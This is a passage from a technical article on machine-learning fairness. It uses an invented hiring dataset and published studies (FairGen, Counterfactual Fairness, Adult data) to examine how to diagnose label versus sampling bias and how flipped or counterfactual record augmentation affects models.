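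Favier and colleagues illustrate this with two invented datasets of men and women with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates. In the first, the women's success rates are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, each two-thirds of the men's rate for the same degree (0, 3/4 and 1). Plotted against each other, these rates lie on a line, so the data could come from label bias in a world where men and women with the same degree have the same chance of success. They could not come from label bias in a world where men and women have equal overall success rates, because the men's true rate would have to be 5/7 and the women's could not exceed 15/37. In the second dataset, men and women do equally well with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate but not with a master's. These data could come from label bias in a world of equal overall rates, but not in one where the same degree gives the same chance. Whether prejudiced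 labels could have caused a gap therefore depends on which kind of equality the developer thinks should hold, and the developer has to choose that before making a diagnosis.

Favier and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from a practical tool. The tests require the exact outcome rate for every combination of features, which no real dataset provides. They also assume that bias depends only on group and label, a simplification that makes the mathematics possible. Even when a history fits, many versions of it usually do, so the developer needs other information to choose among them.

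### Watching the model as flipped copies are added

Sharma and colleagues (2020) suggest that watching a model's accuracy and bias change as data is added could help to tell sampling bias from label bias. Their method adds flipped copies in stages, the most realistic first, so a developer can train a model at each stage and compare the results. Legast and colleagues cite the paper for a different result, that fairness need not reduce accuracy when accuracy is judged against the fairer, augmented data. That result is about reducing bias and does not show that the method can identify the cause of a gap. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey, presents the method only as a remedy for missing people.

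Flipped copies might help diagnose the source of a gap because they push the model to treat men and women with the same features alike. If the labels are sound and the features capture merit, this should reduce accuracy on the real records only slightly. If managers wrongly rejected many women, the model has to depart from their decisions to treat women fairly, so its measured accuracy should fall as the gap closes.

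To try this on the two histories, suppose a simple model learns from sex and qualification and hires everyone whose estimated chance of being hired is above one half. The table shows its results on the recorded data before the developer adds any copies and after adding all of them. The firm's actual record stands in for the missing-hires history because it fits that history closely.

| Record | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Parity gap before | Parity gap after |
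|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's record (fits missing hires) | 80% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Record left by wrongful rejections | 75% | 70% | 0.60 | 0 |

With the firm's record, the model hires exactly the qualified people both before and after the copies are added. With wrongful rejections, it initially hires no women, because the recorded hiring rate for qualified women is only 0.42. Once the copies are added, it hires qualified women too. Its accuracy falls from 75% to 70% when measured against the managers' decisions, but rises from 60% to 80% when measured against who deserved to be hired.

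The diagnosis works here only because the example meets the assumption about features and merit. If the managers had been right to reject those women for a reason that is not in the file, such as a failed practical test, the record would be identical. Accuracy would fall by the same five points, but this time the model would really be less accurate. And if prejudiced managers had also filled in the qualification column, as described earlier, the developer would have the firm's own table and would see no change in accuracy. The developer can't use accuracy on the recorded labels to check whether those labels are right, because it is measured against them.

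The gap of 0.20 that remains in the firm's record may come from missing people, even though it looks like discrimination that the copies failed to remove. If 75 hired women are missing, about 103 of the original 175 women were qualified (59%), nearly the same as for men, and the model's gap among all the applicants would be about 0.01. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if missing people have made one group look worse but not the other, a model that is fair in the full population will usually show a gap on the incomplete data. A developer who kept adjusting until the gap disappeared would favour women over comparable men.

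The theory of Favier and colleagues suggests a more informative way to use the flip. The developer trains a model that includes the protected attribute, then scores each person with their real attribute and again with it reversed. If people with the same features deserve the same chance, plotting one set of scores against the other should give nearly a straight line under label bias, while under sampling bias the odds should do so. This test uses the pattern across many kinds of people instead of a single accuracy figure, but it still assumes that the bias did not depend on people's features.

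### Diagnosing bias with summary measures

Hinnefeld and colleagues tested whether six fairness measures react differently to missing people and prejudiced labels. They used records of 129,993 Americans, each with a score for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services, and treated a score above 0.5 as the true favourable outcome. To create label bias, they lowered the threshold to 0.3 for white people and raised it to 0.7 for Black people. To create sampling bias, they kept every Black person but only 80% of high-scoring and 20% of low-scoring white people. They then trained separate models on the unbiased data, on data with each bias alone, and on data with both.

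In one experiment, Hinnefeld and colleagues made the true rates equal by using only white people and assigning race at random. All six measures correctly ranked the unbiased data as the least biased, and both kinds of bias changed most of the measures by about the same amount. The other experiment used the original data, in which 54% of white people and 12% of Black people had the favourable outcome. All six measures indicated substantial bias even in the data to which the researchers had added none, and adding label bias hardly changed most of them. The measures could not distinguish bias from a real difference in outcomes. The researchers conclude that without an outside source of certainty about the truth, interpreting fairness measures takes "a healthy dose of human judgement".

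Ceccon and colleagues tried to do better with a measure designed for each problem. They first studied how much damage different biases do in five tabular and two medical imaging datasets. They altered only the training and validation data, and tested each model on unaltered data. Randomly removing members of the disadvantaged group made little difference. On the Adult data, the equal opportunity gap between men and women was 0.08 with all the women included and 0.09 with 80% of them removed, though it rose to 0.21 when no women were left. Label bias did far more harm. When they relabeled 20% of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap rose to 0.21, and at 80% it was 0.52. In a chest X-ray dataset, the gap between men and women rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and then to 0.40 at the same two rates of label bias.

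The damage was greatest where the features contained strong proxies for the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength by training a classifier to predict that attribute from the other features. They scored the classifier by the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.93 for sex in the Adult data and above 0.99 in the X-rays. It was 0.68 for race in Folktables, a census-based dataset, where even changing every favourable label in the disadvantaged group raised the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09.

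These results are a good reason to worry more about prejudiced labels than about low numbers, but they do not show that missing people are harmless. Removing women at random leaves the proportion of high earners among them unchanged. In the missing-hires history, every lost file belongs to a hired woman, which lowers the recorded proportion of women who were hired. Legast and colleagues tested both kinds of loss. Random loss had little effect, but losses that depended on a person's score or outcome made models less fair when the other features were poor predictors.

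Ceccon and colleagues combine three measures into a data bias profile, which needs no outside information. The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share. The separation difference, meant to detect label bias, compares how well a model's scores separate favourable from unfavourable outcomes within each group and across the two. The third measure is the proxy score just described. When they added each type of bias to their datasets, the matching measure rose and the others stayed mostly flat, except in Compas, a dataset on reoffending, where the separation difference hardly moved.

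On the firm's data, the profile would not distinguish the two histories. The record has 100 men and 100 women, so the representation difference is zero, even if 75 hired women are missing. The separation difference, once its terms are combined, depends on whether hired men outrank rejected applicants more often than hired women do. If qualification is the only feature, it is zero for both histories, since 83% of hired men and 83% of hired women are qualified. If the file also shows who played in the women's sports league, the model can tell men from women and scores women lower. The separation difference is then about 0.16 for the firm's record and 0.21 for the record that wrongful rejections would leave. Both figures would point to label bias, even though missing files could have produced the first. Ceccon and colleagues present the profile as a proof of concept. Their tests of missing people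 removed people only at random, so they do not cover this case.

### Why collecting more records may not help

When the diagnosis is uncertain, gathering more data may not help. If the managers are prejudiced, more records of their decisions make the estimate more precise without correcting it. With 100 women in the record, the estimated hiring rate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 women, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points, but the estimate would still be near 30% when the true rate is 60%.

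*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) showed that this can also mislead developers about whether things are improving. The study tested active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which cases people should label next. Several versions choose cases partly to reduce the gap between groups. The researchers used the Adult data and created a hypothetical "true" label by changing randomly chosen women from low to high earners until the share of high earners was the same for men and women. The algorithms learned only from the original labels. They started with five men and five women and added one label at a time, up to a limit of 200. The researchers repeated this on ten random splits of the data.

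The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by the original labels, and a fairness-aware method narrowed the difference as it collected more data. But the model was less accurate for women when judged by the hypothetical true labels, and the difference grew, so the algorithm had misidentified the disadvantaged group. Accuracy for women probably looked high because few women have a high income in the original labels, so a model that nearly always predicts a low income for women will usually match them. Of the five methods compared, the one that picks the cases where the model is least certain looked fairest by the original labels but was the least fair by the true labels.

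Li and colleagues found the same pattern with real labels, using 1,471 tweets that had each been marked as offensive or not by around ten crowd workers. The biased label for each tweet was the judgement of the worker who was most biased against African American English. For the true labels, they used earlier majority votes by workers who had been told to consider context. As the model learned from more tweets, the accuracy gap between dialects shrank when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against the earlier votes. This was a deliberately bad case, and they acknowledge that the earlier votes may contain some bias too. The Adult experiment also depends on true labels that they made up. Together these results show that measured and real progress can go in opposite directions, but not how often this happens.

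### Evidence from outside the records

Li and colleagues write that the presence of label bias "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone". Label bias is a mismatch between the recorded label and what the developer wants to predict, and the records contain only the label. The developer has to compare the records with something else, and missing people and prejudiced labels call for different evidence.

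Missing people are usually easier to check for than prejudiced labels, because they often appear in other records. The firm's payroll would show whether it hired 30 women or 105. The recruitment agency may still know how many candidates it sent. Legast and colleagues cite Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024), who diagnose bias by comparing training data with operational records and population statistics. Population figures are a weaker guide than a payroll, since the people who apply for a job may differ from the general population.

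To check the labels, the firm can have independent reviewers judge a random sample of old applications again, with names and other signs of sex removed. If they review 28 of the 70 rejected women, then in the wrongful-rejections history they should find about 12 who deserved to be hired, and in the missing-hires history they should find none. Real reviewers will disagree with some decisions for ordinary reasons, so they should review rejected men as well, and the firm should compare the rates of disagreement for women and men. The reviewers need the original applications rather than the managers' summaries, which would pass on the managers' view of who was qualified.

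An audit tests the decision-makers directly. The auditor sends the firm pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex and compares how often the firm responds to men and to women. This gives strong evidence about current prejudice, but a developer repairing ten years of records also needs to know whether the same people and practices were in place throughout that period.

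Later outcomes, when they exist, can help show whether the managers were prejudiced. If the managers demanded more of women than of men, the women they hired should on average do better in the job than the men. But if they turned down deserving women more or less at random, the women they did hire would perform no better than the men, so equal performance does not rule out prejudice. The firm also has no performance data for the people whose rejections are in question. It could find out how they did elsewhere, but that is slow and raises privacy problems. Promotions and pay rises are poor substitutes for performance because, as Li and colleagues observe, managers decide those too.

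Of these, reviewing old applications is probably the most worthwhile for a firm that has kept them. It examines the past decisions directly, gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong, and shows which kinds of women the managers underrated. The reviewed files are also more useful for testing the repaired model than for training it. Ceccon and colleagues found that adding members of the disadvantaged group to the training data often did little to improve fairness, and they recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled records for evaluation.

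## Copying each record with the protected attribute reversed

Once the developer has a view of what caused the gap, the simplest augmentation to try is the one Sharma and colleagues introduced, which pairs every record with a copy whose protected attribute is reversed. In the same year, Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar method in *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority* and illustrated the reasoning with the example of shortlisting people for interviews. If the system invited a woman, it should also have invited her had she been a man, and the same goes for men. They call a dataset in which everyone has such a counterpart "ideal", by analogy with an experiment that would require going back in time and changing one fact about each person.

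Nobody can observe what a person's record would have been with the protected attribute reversed, so the flipped copy assumes that nothing else in the record would have changed and that the right label would have been the same. Other methods relax one or both assumptions. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that the developer may copy the original label, estimate a new one or leave it blank. The 2020 method copies the original label.

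### Building the augmented data

The developer first sets aside some real records for testing and copies only the rest. Otherwise, the training data could include a flipped copy of a test applicant's record, identical except for the protected attribute, and the model would already have been trained on the answer.

1. Copy each training record, reverse the protected attribute, and keep everything else.
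2. Sort the real records into the four group-label cells (hired men, rejected men, hired women, rejected women) and find clusters of similar people within each cell.
3. Score each copy for realism by comparing it with the clusters of the cell it has joined. The copy of a hired man, for example, is now a hired woman, so the comparison is with real hired women.
4. Rank the copies from most to least realistic.
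5. Add the top few per cent to the real data, train a model and record its accuracy and gaps. Then add the next few per cent and train again.
6. Choose the stage with the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

The clustering in step 2 uses k-means, a standard algorithm that starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the centres settle. According to *FairGen*, a copy's realism is the inverse of its largest distance from any centre in its cell:

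$$\text{realism}(x) = \frac{1}{\max_{c} \lVert x - c \rVert}$$

where $c$ runs over the centres found among real people with the copy's new protected attribute and its label. Distances depend on the units, so the developer has to put the features on a common scale first, or an income in dollars will swamp everything else.

Scoring copies by their largest distance from a cluster centre can favour unrealistic ones when a cell contains several distinct kinds of people. Suppose the hired women fall into two clusters, one with about 2 years of experience and one with about 20. A copy with 3 years is 17 years from the farther centre and scores 1/17. A copy with 11 years is 9 years from both and scores 1/9, so it enters the data first, although no real hired woman resembles it. Scoring by distance from the nearest centre would add the copy with 3 years first, which is more sensible.

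According to *Representation Bias in Data*, the copies are ranked out of concern that too many synthetic entries would pollute the dataset. That concern is reasonable, but similarity to existing entries with the same protected attribute and label is a poor guide when the labels are prejudiced. If managers hired only women with exceptional qualifications, a man they hired with ordinary qualifications will differ from the hired women. His copy will rank low, even though it gives the model an example of the kind of woman the managers wrongly rejected.

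### Which copies narrow the gap

Copying the firm's 200 records with the protected attribute reversed gives 200 copies, which fall into four kinds. The table shows how the hiring rates in the data change when the developer adds all the copies of just one kind.

| Copies added | Number | Men hired | Women hired | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.30 |
| Hired men as hired women | 60 | 60 of 100 | 90 of 160 | 0.0375 |
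| Rejected women as rejected men | 70 | 60 of 170 | 30 of 100 | 0.053 |
| Rejected men as rejected women | 40 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 140 | 0.39 |
| Hired women as hired men | 30 | 90 of 130 | 30 of 100 | 0.39 |
| All four kinds | 200 | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0 |

A copy narrows the gap if it adds a hired woman or a rejected man, and widens it if it adds a rejected woman or a hired man. Adding every copy that narrows the gap would reverse it, with women hired at a rate of 0.56 and men at 0.35 in the resulting data.

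Each additional copy also helps less than the one before. Adding 30 of the hired men as women raises the women's rate to 60 out of 130 and leaves a gap of 0.138, so those 30 copies remove 0.162. The next 30 remove only 0.101, because each new record joins a larger pool and changes its average less. This property, called submodularity, makes greedy selection work well. At each step, the developer adds whichever copy narrows the gap most. The firm starts with hired men copied as women and, after about eight of them, mixes in rejected women copied as men. The gap reaches zero after about 60 copies, roughly 35 of the first kind and 25 of the second, and no smaller set would close it.

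The two kinds of copies that narrow the parity gap are nearly interchangeable by that measure, but a model learns different things from them. Adding the firm's 60 hired men as women, 50 of them qualified, raises the estimated chance that a qualified woman is hired from 0.63 to 0.83, the same as a qualified man's. Adding the 70 rejected women as men, 15 of them qualified, instead lowers the qualified man's chance from 0.83 to 0.67. A developer who thinks the managers judged men correctly and women too harshly should prefer the first kind.

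The choice of which records to copy also changes the predicted number of hires. With the 60 hired men added as women, a model's scores for the original 200 applicants would add up to 106 expected hires, compared with the 90 the firm hired. The higher total may be right if the managers wrongly rejected women, but it will be a problem for a firm that uses the scores to forecast how many people it will hire. Adding copies of all four kinds of record in equal proportion avoids this, because the share of hires in the data stays at 45%.

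### Adding the copies in stages

Ranking by realism usually mixes the four kinds. Suppose, for simplicity, that the ranking takes the same share *q* of each, so that *q* = 0.5 means half of the copies of every kind, and that the copies at each stage are a fair cross-section of their kind. The parity gap in the training data is then

$$\text{gap}(q) = 0.30 \times \frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

The table shows this gap at five stages, along with the scores a well-fitted model would give if it used sex and qualification. The last column is the difference in average score between the real men and the real women, excluding the copies.

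| Share of copies added | Gap in training data | Score of qualified men | Score of qualified women | Gap in mean score, real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

As copies are added, the gap in the training data falls much faster than the gap in the model's scores. With three-quarters of the copies added, a developer who looked only at the data would think the gap was almost gone, but the model's scores for real men and women would still differ by 0.15. The copies make the women in the data more like the men, including in how many are qualified, but they don't change the real women who apply.

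The developer has to choose when to stop adding records by testing the model on real people, and the best point may come before all the reversed records have been added. The theory in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* treats the number of new records in each group-label cell as a separate choice, made to reduce the equal opportunity gap without giving up too much accuracy, and many mixtures are possible between adding none and adding all. If the developer compares ten stages, the final test should use different records from those used to pick the best stage, because the best of ten results on one small set of people is partly luck and will tend to look better than it is.

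### Adding every copy

When the developer adds all the copies, the mathematics becomes simple. Let $n(x, y, a)$ be the number of real records with features $x$, label $y$ and protected attribute $a$. Flipping moves a copy of each record to the other value of $a$, so the count in the augmented data is

$$n'(x, y, a) = n(x, y, a) + n(x, y, 1-a)$$

The right-hand side is the same for $a = 0$ and $a = 1$. It is simply the number of real people with features $x$ and label $y$, whatever their sex. Every combination of features and label therefore appears equally often among the men and the women of the augmented data, which means that A is independent of the features and the label taken together. It follows that

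$$P'(Y=1 \mid x, a) = P(Y=1 \mid x)$$

where $P'$ refers to the augmented data and $P$ to the real data. The right-hand side is what a model would learn from the real records with the protected column deleted. A flexible model with ample data will therefore learn the same thing from fully flipped data as it would from data without the column.

After the copying, the firm's data has 200 records for each sex, 100 of them for qualified applicants. In each group, 75 qualified and 15 unqualified applicants are hired, for a total of 90. The same operation on the Adult data would turn 21,790 records for men and 10,771 for women into 32,561 for each, and 24% of each group would be high earners.

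The result also holds for some inflexible models. Logistic regression, a common classifier, gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the contributions. Swapping men and women leaves fully flipped data unchanged, so a weight that favours men fits exactly as well as one that favours women by the same amount. Logistic regression minimises a convex measure of error, so the midpoint between these two fits is at least as good as either, and at the midpoint the weight on sex is zero.

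Doubling the data this way adds no information. A margin of error computed from the 400 records would be too small by a factor of about 1.4, because only 200 people applied. A model with a fixed penalty on complexity may fit the data slightly more closely, because each person's error now counts twice while the penalty stays the same.

Randomly shuffling the protected attribute across the whole dataset achieves nearly the same thing as flipping it, with no extra records. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) does this as part of building discrimination-free data to test its measures. Each person keeps their features and label but receives somebody else's sex. This breaks the link between A and everything else on average, but chance can leave a small gap in any one shuffle, while flipping makes the balance exact.

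When there are more than two groups, Sharmanska and colleagues give each person one counterpart for every other value of the attribute. The counting argument still holds because each group then contains a version of every person. For sex and race together, with two values each, the firm's 200 records would become 800. *FairGen* leaves flipped copies out of its test of combined groups because the 2020 paper had not specified how to extend the method beyond two groups.

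### How the parity and average odds gaps are related

Fully flipped data has another useful property. In general, a model cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, but Sharmanska and colleagues point out that equal acceptance rates and equal error rates are compatible if the favourable outcome is equally common in both groups. Flipping every record makes this so. If the shared rate is *p*, the parity gap measured on the augmented data is

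$$\text{parity gap} = p\,(\text{TPR}_1 - \text{TPR}_0) + (1-p)\,(\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_0)$$

and the average odds gap is the same expression with both weights set to one half. In the firm's augmented data *p* is 0.45, so the two measures would be almost the same number, and a change that reduced one would nearly always reduce the other.

The parity gap and the average odds gap can differ widely on the real records. With the wrongful-rejections record, full flipping brings the yes-or-no model's parity gap from 0.60 to zero, but it moves the average odds gap, measured against the managers' labels, from 0.54 to −0.125. The negative value seems to show a bias in favour of women, but it arises because the model accepts qualified women whom the managers rejected, and the measure counts each of them as a false positive.

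With the firm's actual record, the mismatch is reversed. The model trained with the flipped copies has a parity gap of 0.20 but an average odds gap of only 0.02, because its mistakes, judged by the managers' decisions, fall almost equally on men and women.

### What the model does with real applicants

A model trained on the fully flipped data scores every qualified applicant 0.75 and every unqualified applicant 0.15. Sixty of the 100 real men and 40 of the 100 real women are qualified, so the average score is 0.51 for men and 0.39 for women. The remaining difference of 0.12 comes entirely from the difference in qualification rates. It is slightly larger than the explained difference of 0.1125 because flipping uses the combined hiring rates.

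The effect on applicants depends on how the firm uses the scores. If it hires everyone above 0.5, it still hires 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If it instead fills 60 posts from the top of the ranking, the original model gives them all to men, because it ranked all 60 qualified men ahead of the first woman. After flipping, the 100 qualified applicants are tied, and a lottery among them would on average choose 36 men and 24 women. A developer who reported only one of these results would either miss the method's main benefit, which is in the ranking, or overstate its effect on yes-or-no decisions.

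If the file also records who played in the women's sports league, flipping no longer improves even the ranking. It adds men who played in the women's league and women who did not, so the sex column becomes useless, but the league column still identifies the real women. Qualified women still score 0.63, as they did when the developer deleted the sex column. The problem is more obvious in the Adult data, where flipping turns husbands into women recorded as "husband", while the record of every real woman who applies for a loan still looks like a woman's.

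Flipping generally removes any direct dependence on the protected attribute but keeps whatever passes through other features. It does not distinguish between features that are legitimate qualifications, features that are proxies, and features that reflect a training scheme that favoured men. Benítez-Peña and colleagues similarly warn that individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions, can on its own perpetuate inequalities already present in the features. Treating a person and their flipped copy alike is one version of this principle.

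This method cannot equalise overall hiring rates if the groups differ in their features. Benítez-Peña and colleagues show that when a model's predictions differ between groups, any later adjustment that equalises them must treat some people with identical predictions differently according to their group. Flipped copies instead train a model to treat people who differ only in their group alike. A developer who has decided that the whole gap of 0.30 is wrongful needs another method or a better set of features.

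Flipping also keeps prejudiced labels, but spreads them equally across women and men. The firm rejected 15 qualified women, and each now has a male copy also labelled as rejected, which lowers the score of qualified men from 0.83 to 0.75. If 0.83 was the right score, the model now underrates all qualified applicants equally. That may be harmless if the firm only ranks applicants, but it matters if the firm uses a strict cut-off. If it accepted only scores above 0.8, it would previously have hired the qualified men and would now hire nobody.

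Flipping can also affect groups unequally. In the invented university where prejudice lowers women's admission rates and most women apply to medicine, it gives every applicant to medicine an estimated 17% chance of admission, against a fair rate of 20%, and every applicant to computer science 43%, against 40%. Women and men applying to the same programme get the same score, but the overall gap between women and men is 15.6 percentage points, when the fair gap would be 12. Žliobaitė and colleagues rejected combined rates for this reason in 2011, because they turn prejudice against women into prejudice against applicants to medicine.

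Deleting the protected column does the same thing as adding every copy and takes less computation, so it is unclear why anyone would add the copies. The online course book *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* concludes that removing sensitive features helps only with "an extremely narrow notion of fairness", and if the two procedures produce the same model, that conclusion applies to both. The book adds that deletion does nothing for groups about whom the data contains too little information. Flipped copies do not help these groups either. A man's record with the sex changed still describes how a man's features related to his outcome, so if a feature relates to the outcome differently for women, a model cannot learn that from the copies.

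Flipping can still do things that deletion cannot. Some systems expect the protected attribute as an input that the developer cannot remove. An organisation that publishes a dataset may want to keep the column so that others can measure gaps. Partial augmentation also allows results in between, such as the 60 greedily chosen copies, which leave a gap of about 0.11 in the mean scores of real applicants, close to the 0.12 left by all 200.

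If the developer withholds the protected attribute from the model, adding a flipped copy of every record has no effect, because each copy is identical to its original. Copying only some records does have an effect, but only by giving those records more weight. For example, adding copies of the hired men relabelled as women counts those men twice. Sharmanska and colleagues withhold the attribute, but the counterpart records they generate can still affect the model because the generator may alter other features too.

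### Results on the Adult and German Credit data

The largest published comparison among the sources used here, *FairGen*, tested the method indirectly, as a way to make synthetic data fairer. The researchers split each dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing and altered the training part, in one version by adding flipped copies. They trained a generator, a model that produces artificial records resembling the ones it has seen, on the altered data. Then they trained a classifier on the artificial records alone and tested it on the untouched 20%. They did this with three generators, on the Adult data and on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan customers labelled as good or bad risks.

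They measured fairness with ratios, where 1 means equal treatment. The parity ratio divides the lowest group's acceptance rate by the highest, and the odds ratio compares true and false positive rates in a similar way. Balanced accuracy averages the share classified correctly among people with favourable outcomes and the share among people with unfavourable outcomes. Each entry below gives the result without flipped copies, then with them.

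| Data | Generator | Parity ratio | Odds ratio | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | CTGAN | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.59 → 0.61 |
| Adult, sex | Copula GAN | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.52 |
| Adult, sex | Gaussian copula | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
| Adult, race | CTGAN | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| Adult, race | Copula GAN | 0.94 → 0.79 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
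| Adult, race | Gaussian copula | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.55 |
| German Credit, sex | CTGAN | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| German Credit, sex | Copula GAN | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.53 → 0.56 |
| German Credit, sex | Gaussian copula | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.53 → 0.49 |

The team concluded that flipped copies gave worse results than the raw data in most cases. This holds for the odds ratio, which fell in seven of the nine comparisons, and for balanced accuracy, which fell in six, but the parity ratio fell in only four, rose in three and was unchanged in two. The worst results were for race in the Adult data, where two of the three parity ratios fell by 0.15 or more.

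I would not read much into the small differences. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and several of these classifiers are barely above that. A classifier that accepts everyone has a parity ratio of 1, so a high ratio at an accuracy of 0.53 is weak evidence of fairness. The German Credit test set has only 200 people, about 62 of them women, so chance can easily shift the women's acceptance rate by six percentage points. The tables give one figure for each setting and no measure of spread.

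The generator may also exaggerate or lose patterns in its training data, so a poor result could come from the flipped copies, the generator or both. In describing its rival method, the paper says that the classifiers do not use protected attributes. If that applies to the whole experiment, adding a flipped copy of every record would give the classifiers the same features and labels twice, and there would be little reason to expect any improvement. The paper does not state what share of the copies the team added.

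The rival method deletes records instead of adding them. Agarwal, Chaudhari and Bhowmik (2022), in *Simultaneous Improvement of ML Model Fairness and Performance by Identifying Bias*, look for pairs of people who have nearly the same features but differ in protected attribute and outcome, such as a man with a high income and a woman with a low one. They then remove the people with the most such matches. Deletion often beats flipping in the *FairGen* tables, but the comparison favours deletion, since *FairGen* reports results for three deletion rates with each generator and only one result for flipping. Even so, flipping had the higher parity ratio for sex in the Adult data with CTGAN, at 0.97 against 0.95 for the best deletion rate.

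Deletion alone is unlikely to explain the original results for deletion. On the Adult data, with XGBoost, a widely used tree-based classifier, Agarwal and colleagues report that removing 1% of the records cut the parity gap from 0.18 to 0.09 and the average odds gap from 0.19 to −0.01, while accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.85. But 1% is only 217 men and 107 women, and deleting that many high-earning men and low-earning women would move the gap in the data from 0.196 to 0.188. Their procedure also removes features correlated with sex, reweights the remaining records and drops the sex column before training, and those steps probably account for most of the improvement. Of these steps, flipping omits only the removal of correlated features, which is likely to matter more than whether the developer adds or deletes records in data with proxies as strong as Adult's.

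## Making counterfactual records when other features depend on the protected attribute

A flipped copy changes only the protected attribute, so it can describe someone who could not exist, such as a woman recorded as a "husband" in the Adult data. Other copies describe people who could exist but are very rare. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of changing a mortgage applicant's race but not their zip code. Because American neighbourhoods are segregated, the new combination may almost never occur among real applicants.

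The unchanged features also act as proxies for the protected attribute, so the model still learns the old discrimination. *FairGAN* (Xu and Zhang, 2018) describes the same problem in data whose protected column holds random values. The alternative is to change the proxies too, which produces a counterfactual record, an estimate of what the person's whole record would have been if the protected attribute had been different.

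### What would have been different

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision about a person counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. They write *U* for background factors that nothing else in the record causes, such as natural ability, and require that

$$P\big[\hat{Y}_{a}(U)=y \,\big|\, x, a\big] = P\big[\hat{Y}_{a'}(U)=y \,\big|\, x, a\big]$$

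for every prediction *y* and every other value *a′* of the protected attribute. The subscript of $\hat{Y}$ is the value to which the attribute is set. The left side is the chance that a person with features *x* and attribute *a* receives the prediction *y*. The right side is the chance for the same person, with the same background factors, if the attribute had been *a′*. Anything that the attribute influences may change along with it.

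Researchers use the word "counterfactual" in different ways. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define a person's counterfactual as the same record with only the sensitive attribute changed, which is a flipped copy.

To work out what should change, the developer needs a causal diagram, whose arrows show which features influence which others. Suppose the firm's file also contains each applicant's age and test score, and that the firm's training scheme favoured men and raised scores.

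```
sex → league membership
sex → training → test score
ability → test score
test score → hired
sex → hired
```

Men average 65 on the test and women 60. To build the male counterpart of a woman who scored 62, the developer would:

1. Infer her background factors. She is 2 points above the average for women, which the model attributes to ability.
2. Set her sex to male.
3. Recompute whatever lies downstream of sex. A man of the same ability would score 67, and he would not have played in the women's league.

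| Feature | Real record | Flipped copy | Counterfactual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Woman | Man | Man |
| Age | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Played in the women's league | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test score | 62 | 62 | 67 |
| Hired | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Changing the league column in the copies stops league membership from predicting hiring, which flipping gender alone does not do. In the hiring table, if every man's copy becomes a league player and every woman's copy stops being one, 75 of the 100 qualified people with league membership are hired, and so are 75 of the 100 without it. Qualified women then score 0.75, the same as qualified men, instead of 0.63.

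The test score is harder to handle. Giving a woman's 62 and a man's 67 the same label trains the model to give both scores the same outcome. That may be right if the training scheme caused the difference. If the developer accepts the score as a legitimate basis for the decision regardless of what caused the difference, the counterfactual record should keep 62. Kusner and colleagues' main definition makes no such exception, but they mention path-specific versions that let some features influenced by the protected attribute affect the decision.

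Kusner and colleagues also show that ignoring the protected attribute can introduce unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who prices by car colour alone will overcharge people of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the inputs fixes this, because the model can then separate out the part of the colour preference that comes from aggression.

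They tried the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex had affected all of these, so they used only the part of each student's earlier grades and exam score that race and sex did not predict. The root mean squared error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model with every feature and 0.894 for one without race and sex. The other two models' predictions changed when the researchers changed a student's race, but hardly changed when they changed the student's sex. The researchers generated these altered records from their own causal model, so the test depends on that model being right.

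### Matching each person to a real counterpart

A developer who doesn't trust a causal model can look for a real person in the other group instead. Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, argue that such a counterpart is more reliable than a modelled one because the person exists. Popoola and Sheppard match credit applicants in this way:

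1. Choose the features that should determine the decision. For mortgages, they used income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, property value, loan-to-value ratio and loan term.
2. Put these features on a common scale and sort the records into the four group-label cells.
3. For each person, search the cell with the same label and the opposite protected attribute for the record closest on the chosen features.
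4. Discard the match if the distance is too great.
5. Use the matched person's complete record, including features such as address that played no part in the search.

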